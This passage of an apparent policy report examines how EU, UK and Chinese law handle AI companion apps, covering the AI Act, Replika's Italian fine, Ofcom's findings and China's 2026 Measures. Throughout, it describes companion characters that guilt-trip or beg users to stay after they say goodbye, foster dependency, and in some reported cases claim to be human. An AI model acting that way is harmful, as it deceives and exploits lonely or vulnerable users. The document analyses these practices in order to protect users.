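An authority might do better by showing that the app was likely to harm users in general. In the invented product test, the instruction led to about one extra complaint of lost sleep per 1,000 users. That is convincing evidence of an effect, but it is unclear whether such a small risk makes harm "reasonably likely", and the guidelines give no minimum probability. The number of people affected is also a factor under the guidelines. At the same rate, five million users would make about 5,000 extra complaints in two months, though not all would involve significant harm.

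### Why loneliness is not enough under Article 5(1)(b)

The guidelines exclude loneliness from the vulnerabilities protected by Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can experience it. Mara would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which can still cover an app that exploits loneliness.

The same chat log would make a much stronger case if she were 15, because (b) could apply on the basis of her age, and the authority would not have to prove that the pleas impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines also recommend a precautionary approach when the evidence of harm to children and other protected groups is uncertain. One of their examples is a system that simulates human emotions, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it.

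Point (b) can also cover older and disabled people, but only if the app exploits a vulnerability that comes from their age or disability. A healthy 80-year-old who is lonely after his wife's death would probably not qualify for that reason alone.

### Disclosure and complaints

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. Providers must inform people by the first interaction, but unlike New York's 2025 law, Article 50 does not require a reminder every three hours. Mara's app could display a notice once and still let the character claim to lie awake.

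Article 50 also doesn't specify how a character must answer when someone asks whether it is human. Phillips found that some Character.AI characters were still claiming to be human in November. An authority would have to decide whether the notice elsewhere in the app was enough. The European Commission accepts that deception can distort people's behaviour despite a notice. Article 5 could apply in that case if there was also significant harm.

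Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Those whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The marks would not help Mara much, because she already knows that she is talking to software. They might help the victim of a romance scam discover that a partner's photographs were AI-generated, if the scammer's tools added the marks and nobody removed them.

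Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. Mara, her sister or a researcher could complain without proving harm. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't guarantee the complainant a decision.

Like American attorneys general, these authorities can demand a company's documents and data. EU product safety law also lets them acquire products under a cover identity to test them.

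A complaint may still have to pass through several offices. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls enforcement of Article 5 "highly fragmented and decentralized". If a problem crosses borders, the national authority must inform the Commission and the other countries' authorities. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, gives more enforcement work to the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A single office would help with an app that behaves the same way in all 27 countries, but it would need staff who can assess psychological evidence as well as software.

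### Who has to report an incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The provider must report once it finds that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death. Before it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. This restriction would help preserve the model version that a harmed person had used.

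Most companion apps are not high-risk systems under the Act. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and does not mention companionship. It does include emotion recognition from biometric data, which might cover an app that infers sadness from a user's voice but would not cover one that infers it from typed messages.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Those for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before then. Providers of voice companions that count as high-risk therefore have more than an extra year without a reporting duty. The provider of a text companion like Mara's would not have had this duty even without the postponement.

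Developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes how they can comply. It sets a deadline of 10 days for an initial report on a death and 15 days for one on serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. Companies that follow the code should also look for incidents in news reports and other outside sources, and make it easier for users to report them.

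The code makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that these developers must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. This mainly covers threats such as election interference, so a developer could test for it thoroughly without checking how its model responds when a lonely person says goodbye.

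| Company | Must it report serious harm to a user under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Provider of a typical text companion | No |
| Provider of a high-risk companion | Yes, in practice from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Developer of one of the most powerful models | Yes, if its model is involved |

If Mara's app used a model from a large developer, that developer might have to report her case but might never learn of it. The company that wrote the character's instructions would not have to report it. If the app ran on a small open model, neither company would have to report the case. Anyone could still describe it using the OECD's reporting framework, but the framework does not require companies to respond.

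### Italy's action against Replika

A European regulator has already used data protection law against a companion app. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, and found that the app had no real age check.

Two years later, the authority fined Luka €5 million. It did so because Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had not properly verified users' ages, according to a 2026 report by DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po, and the European consumer organisation BEUC.

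None of these failings depends on whether Replika manipulated anyone. A company with a valid legal basis, a clear privacy policy and strict age checks could still have characters that beg adults to stay. The Garante's concern for fragile users helps to explain why it acted urgently in 2023, but the regulator did not establish that Replika's messages had changed those users' behaviour or harmed them.

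The order may still have reduced harm, since complaints of sexual harassment in Replika's app store reviews fell after Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023. An authority that can prove a privacy violation may be able to change an app's behaviour without proving psychological harm.

Data protection law can also help users collect evidence. Mara can ask for a copy of her personal data, which the company must normally provide within a month. She should receive her chats and the memories stored about her, but probably not the character's hidden instructions, because they are not information about her. She can also complain to Ireland's data protection authority.

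### Proposals to change EU law

The clinic and BEUC think existing law poorly protects users of AI companions. They tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI using profiles of vulnerable users. They found that Replika had strong safeguards but encouraged dependency, and that Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content. My AI restricted some features for young people but still raised concerns.

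The report argues that AI companions violate Article 5(1)(a) because of their design. This goes further than the Commission's guidelines, under which a humanlike companion is legal if it is not likely to cause significant harm. The report also argues that the significant harm requirement often excludes psychological harm. The guidelines explicitly include psychological harm, so the main difficulty is proving it.

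The report's first proposal is that the AI Act should recognise psychological damage from dependency and manipulation without requiring physical harm. This would make the Commission's non-binding interpretation part of the law, but Mara would still have to show that her harm was significant and that the app had caused it. A ban on pressuring people who have said goodbye, like Connecticut's rule for minors, would not require proof of either.

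The report also proposes common EU liability rules that ease the burden of proof and provide compensation for psychological damage. The EU has already done part of this in its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for medically recognised psychological damage, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a defect caused the damage, but the claimant must still show that this is likely. Mara's medication could prevent her from showing this. The Commission withdrew a further proposal on AI liability in 2025.

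The report's third proposed remedy is stronger collective redress, building on a 2020 EU directive that already lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people. Group claims are useful for harms too small for anyone to sue over alone. They would also make it worthwhile to pay for expert analysis of a company's product tests, which one user could rarely afford. But people who lost sleep for different reasons might still need separate assessments.

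For the longer term, the report recommends using the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, to ban addictive features, exploitative personalisation and AI that impersonates licensed professionals. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, so any new duties are probably years away.

Technology trade groups argue that the EU should enforce its existing consumer laws before adding another. The argument has some merit, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already bans misleading and aggressive practices. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that the directive does not require significant harm. An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise take. In separate guidance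 from 2021, the Commission counted continuing to use an online service as such a decision. A consumer authority could therefore investigate manipulative goodbyes now, without waiting to learn whether they cause lasting harm.

Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique replies that the directive is outdated and lacks force in digital markets. The directive's average-consumer test poorly suits an AI companion that learns what affects one particular person. A test case against an app that often manipulates users when they say goodbye would show whether the existing law is enough. If the authority lost despite having the logs and the company's experiments, the case for a new law would be much stronger.

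A broad ban on "addictive" features could also remove features that comfort people, such as an AI companion's memory or its friendly check-ins. A rule against companions trying to keep users talking after they clearly say goodbye would be less likely to do that.

### What Ofcom found, and what UK law misses

The AI Act does not cover services offered only in the United Kingdom, where the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act. On 24 November 2026, Ofcom published a discussion paper on how people in the UK use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety (*Artificial Intimacy*, 2026). The same day, it announced research showing that both children and adults were turning to chatbots for companionship (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026).

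Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. About 35% of the children who used chatbots did so daily, and more than half used them for homework or hobbies. Among users aged 8 to 17, 9% had used a chatbot for company or to have someone to talk to.

The 9% includes every child who has used a chatbot this way, whether once or every night, so it doesn't measure overreliance or manipulation. It is also a share of users rather than of all children, so it can't be compared directly with the American survey in which 52% of teenagers regularly used AI companions. Still, it shows that only a minority of British children use chatbots for companionship, though enough do to justify closer study.

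Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers. Coverage depends on how a service works, regardless of how attached people become to it.

| Type of chatbot | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Part of a service where users share content with one another | Yes |
| Searches several websites or databases to answer | Yes |
| Can generate pornographic content | Yes, with strict age checks for pornographic images, video and audio |
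| Talks only to its user and does none of these things | No |

The Act would probably cover an app where people publish characters for others to use, but a private companion like Mara's could fall entirely outside it. The private companion might still have more influence over her, because it remembers months of conversation.

In January, Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, an AI companion provider whose service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). The investigation concerns age checks for pornography, so, as with Italy's fine, a finding against the company would not establish that its characters manipulated anyone.

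The UK government plans to close part of the gap by using a new power to bring more chatbots under the Act. Its *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) sets out a consultation, running from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027, on how to use that power. Ofcom could then investigate standalone services and fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The government acknowledges that harm is hard to spot because chatbots talk to people in private, often for hours.

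The proposals concern illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and messages that encourage suicide. Messages begging a lonely adult to stay are not illegal content, so Ofcom would gain no clear power over Mara's companion even if the Act covered the app. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces UK consumer law, may be better able to act. Since April 2025, it has been able to fine companies for misleading or aggressive practices without first going to court.

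Ofcom could still improve the evidence by using fictional accounts to compare how companion apps respond to a child's goodbye and an adult's. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced that its staff would use fictional accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds to see what social media and video services show children, and that it was also researching chatbots. Ofcom would learn more if it also surveyed young people about how they felt when they tried to stop chatting.

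## China's rules for humanlike AI services

China regulates companion apps more directly than the European Union or Britain. Since 15 July 2026, providers have had to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and authorities can enforce this rule without proving that anyone suffered harm. The rule is part of the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other government bodies, including the police ministry, issued on 10 April. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, gives the full text.

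*告别“赛博恋人”？* (程, 2026) reports that a CAC official said humanlike services show promise in childcare and keeping older people company, but can endanger children's health, information security and users' lives. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which more than a fifth said they wanted to talk only to AI. The survey can't show whether AI made these children withdraw or whether withdrawn children turned to AI.

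In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analyse a draft of the rules. They trace the approach to China's earlier limits on children's gaming and internet use, and note that Chinese policy discussions often cite the Character.AI case.

### Which services the rules cover

The Measures cover AI services offered to the public in China that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide "sustained emotional interaction". They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless these involve sustained emotional interaction. Mara's companion would clearly fall under the rules. A general assistant is harder to classify, because someone might use it for spreadsheets and also confide in it regularly.

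The CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published the draft on 27 December 2025. The draft lacked the word "sustained" and the list of exclusions, and Singer and Sheehan warned that it could cover nearly all public chatbots. The final wording is narrower, but Just Security calls the meaning of "sustained emotional interaction" murky and notes that providers must largely decide for themselves whether it applies.

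Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing to make the test more precise. A conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style". An outside tester could judge only the third from the replies. A provider might also escape the rules by switching off emotion recognition, even if its characters still begged users to stay.

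The Measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

### What providers must do

Article 8 prohibits excessive flattery that induces dependence or addiction and damages users' real relationships. It also prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their interests. Both bans protect adults but seem to require proof of a bad result. If Mara's companion made her feel guilty and she stayed another twenty minutes, the authorities would have to decide whether staying was an unreasonable decision against her interests.

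Article 19 would be easier to enforce. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking a command or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. This could cover both the "one more thing" hook and a guilt trip, and the chat log could prove the violation. The main uncertainty is whether an ordinary goodbye counts as a request to leave. A provider could argue that only a set command such as "exit" counts. On that reading, the rule would not cover most of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found.

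Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them to watch their time. The text applies the two-hour reminder to all users, although Latham & Watkins describe it as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. California requires break reminders only for users the provider knows to be minors. If a Chinese provider finds that a user is becoming overdependent, it must also show a prominent message, such as a pop-up, saying that the content comes from AI.

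If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene with suitable help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The rule on financial loss could help romance scam victims who tell their chatbot about the payments.

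Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for other humanlike services. Providers must identify minors and offer a special mode with time limits, reminders of real life and controls for guardians. Guardians can receive risk warnings, see an overview of the child's use, block characters and limit spending. Providers must also give older people guidance and clear safety warnings, and respond promptly to requests for help.

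Users can copy and delete their chats. The provider may not give the chats to a third party unless the law provides otherwise or the user clearly agrees. It must also let users and the public submit complaints, set a deadline for answering and tell people the result. Mara could save a copy of her companion's pleas and complain about them. But her complaint would go to the company, and the Measures don't specifically require the company to keep the character's hidden instructions or the model version that wrote the messages.

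The final text is stricter than the draft in some ways and weaker in others.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Users' emotions | Assess emotions and level of dependence | Identify safety risks, and act on distress or dependence when found |
| Explicit suicide plans | A human takes over the chat | No human takeover required |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
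| Companions for older people | May not imitate their relatives | No such ban |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal data |
| Serious safety hazards | Keep records and tell the authorities | Keep records |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Singer and Sheehan had expected the CAC to soften the rule on training data because companies depend on that data to improve their models. They also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who objected that the human takeover could make a crisis worse by suddenly bringing a stranger into a conversation the user thought was private.

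### Security assessments and penalties

A provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace authority when it launches a humanlike service or adds related features. It must do so again if new technology significantly changes the service, if it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or if it may threaten national security or the public interest. Authorities can also order an assessment. Because every launch requires an assessment, the rule also applies to small apps, which Virginia's proposed reporting threshold would have left out.

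The report covers safety measures, training data, how the provider identifies and handles crises, protections for minors and older people, complaints, and the correction of serious problems. It must also give the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. California's annual report on crisis referrals doesn't include those figures, which makes it harder to compare apps of different sizes.

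However, the final list does not specifically mention manipulation, dependence or attempts to keep users from leaving. The draft would have required providers to assess their compliance with a range of articles, including the ones on dependence and leaving a chat. Under the final list, a provider could cover every item in its report without testing how its characters respond when users say goodbye.

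The provincial authority shares the reports with other departments and reviews them in writing each year. It can inspect the provider in person, and it can order a new assessment if the provider did not follow the rules. The Measures don't require anyone to publish the assessment or have an outside auditor check it, so independent researchers may learn nothing new.

App stores must check that a humanlike service has completed its assessment and filings. If a service breaks the rules, the store must take action such as refusing to list the app, displaying a warning, or suspending or removing it. This helps enforce the rules even against a company that ignores the regulator, but a store that checks only the paperwork would not notice a manipulative character.

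If no other law sets a penalty, authorities can warn or publicly criticise the provider, order it to correct the problem and make it stop registering new users. A provider that refuses, or whose violation is serious, can lose the right to offer the service and be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. Even the higher fine is trivial for a large company and far below the EU's maximum of €35 million or more, so losing the right to offer the service is the more serious threat.

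### No general duty to report incidents

The Measures don't require a provider to tell the authorities when its service harms someone. Under Article 24, a provider that finds a major safety risk in its service must take action, such as limiting a feature or suspending the service, and keep records. The authorities might learn of the incident later through a security assessment, an inspection or a complaint, but the Measures have no equivalent of the EU's 15-day reporting deadline for high-risk systems. Other Chinese laws still apply and may require providers to report some incidents.

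The draft did include a reporting duty, but its wording was troubling because it focused on users. If a provider found that a user had a major safety hazard, it would have had to restrict or end that person's service, keep records and inform the authorities. A company might have had to cut off someone in distress and report them to the state. The final version refers to risks in the service instead and drops the reporting duty. That protects users from such reports, but the regulator may not hear promptly about a dangerous product.

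A better rule would require the provider to report the event without naming the user. For example, the provider could report that a character had encouraged self-harm, along with the model version, the hidden instructions and how the provider responded. The authority could ask for the user's identity only if the investigation required it, and under separate legal safeguards.

### Monitoring what users feel

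The final text no longer requires providers to assess every user's emotions and dependence, but they will probably still have to monitor conversations. They must identify safety risks promptly and be able to warn about overdependence, and the security assessment covers how they identify people in extreme situations. A company that never looked for signs of distress would struggle to show that it had met these duties.

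Early detection could save lives, because a companion app may learn about a suicide plan before anyone else does, and a call to a relative could bring help that a pop-up can't. The case for monitoring dependence is weaker because the danger is usually less immediate and detectors produce many false alarms, as the tests on donated chats showed. A mistaken reminder that a character is AI does little harm, but a mistaken call to an emergency contact can reveal something the user had told nobody else. If Mara had named her sister as her emergency contact, the call would go to one of the people she had been confiding about. The Measures don't require a human to check the conversation before the provider makes such a call.

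The monitoring also depends on users giving up their anonymity. Providers must collect users' ages and, where needed, the details of a guardian or emergency contact. In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, 钟 (2026) found that several apps, including EVE and MoMood, now require people who say they are adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Anyone who stole such a database could therefore link people's confessions to their legal identities.

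The rules also restrict political content. Article 8 forbids providers from generating material that incites subversion, violates "core socialist values", promotes "historical nihilism" or spreads rumours, and the same list includes encouraging suicide. The ban directly covers only what the service generates, but providers have reason to analyse users' political remarks because they must control how their characters respond to them. If a user told an AI companion that she was depressed about a relative's arrest, one system might flag both her distress and the political subject.

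The Measures require providers to protect privacy, but they don't limit the use of emotional monitoring to preventing harm. They also allow a company to hand over chats when another law requires it. Users who fear that officials might use companion chats to find critics could stop confiding in the app, including about suicide, although these provisions don't show that officials have done so. Storing emotional flags separately, deleting them quickly and barring their use in political investigations would reduce the danger. Time-based reminders and the rule on leaving a chat don't require a company to infer anyone's emotions.

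### What has changed since July

The clearest effect of the rules was that companies withdrew features before the rules began. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that on 15 July they would close their custom AI agents, the characters that users could create or choose. Tencent's Yuanbao had closed its version on 30 June. Doubao attributed the decision to a product adjustment. In *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), a report by the Guangdong news outlet 南都N视频, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan gave the more convincing explanation that the platforms hosted too many user-made agents to check whether each one had become an emotional companion, so closing the feature was safer.

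The same report shows that the press played a large part in detection. Its reporters tested companion apps in April and May, before the Measures took effect, and found youth modes that users could skip with one tap, sexualised characters and payments to unlock intimate scenes. By late May, local regulators in Hangzhou had made the app EchoMe leave the app stores to fix its problems. Another app, Zhumengdao, added age checks. When the reporters returned to a third app after 15 July, it had introduced identity checks but still offered many sexually suggestive characters.

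On 20 July, the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online, according to 彭's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026). Its targets included AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content, and it would check whether youth modes worked. 南都N视频 quotes a commentator who said Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 agents that broke the rules. These actions show authorities can remove characters quickly, but it is unclear from the 14,000 figure how many of the agents manipulated users or how many were harmless.

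Most of this evidence concerns sexual content and age checks, which inspectors can recognise from a character's profile or a sign-up screen. To test whether a chatbot pressures users to stay, inspectors have to converse with it, for example by using scripted goodbyes like those in the Harvard study.

Technical standards could help by defining what inspectors should measure. Singer and Sheehan report that China's cybersecurity standards committee had invited submissions for a standard to accompany the rules. On the day the Measures took effect, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) quoted an official of the national electronics standards institute who said supporting standards still needed work. Zhang Linghan told 南都N视频 there was no quantitative standard for deciding when an app induces addiction or when a user's emotions require human intervention.

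Without such standards, a company may do whatever is easiest to show an inspector. The education scholar Yao Rong told 钟 that pop-ups and a youth mode do not prove that a platform has met its duty, because the product may still encourage people to keep talking and become more dependent. Little seems to have been published about enforcement since August, though regulators may have acted without announcing it. The evidence so far shows that companies changed their products, but not that users became less dependent or were harmed less.

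### What lonely users lost

The magazine report *“擦边”，一夜终结* (中国新闻周刊, 2026) describes the distress the closures caused. One woman had confided in an AI character for about a year and a half, after people around her dismissed her problems as self-pity. She cried when Doubao announced the closure. Another woman had created an agent with the voice and memories of her boyfriend, who had died in a car accident in June. Four days after finishing it, she learned that it would disappear, and said it felt like losing him again.

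These accounts show that removing a companion can itself cause relational harm, though not how many people suffered or for how long. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek social comfort as well as restricting misuse. Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while, so removing them without offering an alternative could leave some people worse off.

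The Measures did not ban either woman's companion, since both users appear to have been adults. The companies chose to close the whole feature, probably because checking every character would have cost more. A rule aimed at manipulation can therefore also lead companies to remove supportive characters when they can't easily tell them from manipulative ones. The law journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures for using too narrow a standard to identify vulnerable groups, and proposes considering people's mental condition as well. That could direct help to adults in distress, but providers would have to collect even more sensitive information.

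Some protections for these users would require no monitoring. The Measures require providers to give notice before ending a service, when possible, but set no minimum period. Doubao announced its closure on 3 July, twelve days in advance, and said that users' agent data would be unavailable after 15 October. A longer notice period, an easy way to save old conversations and information about human support would have helped users whose companions had caused no harm.
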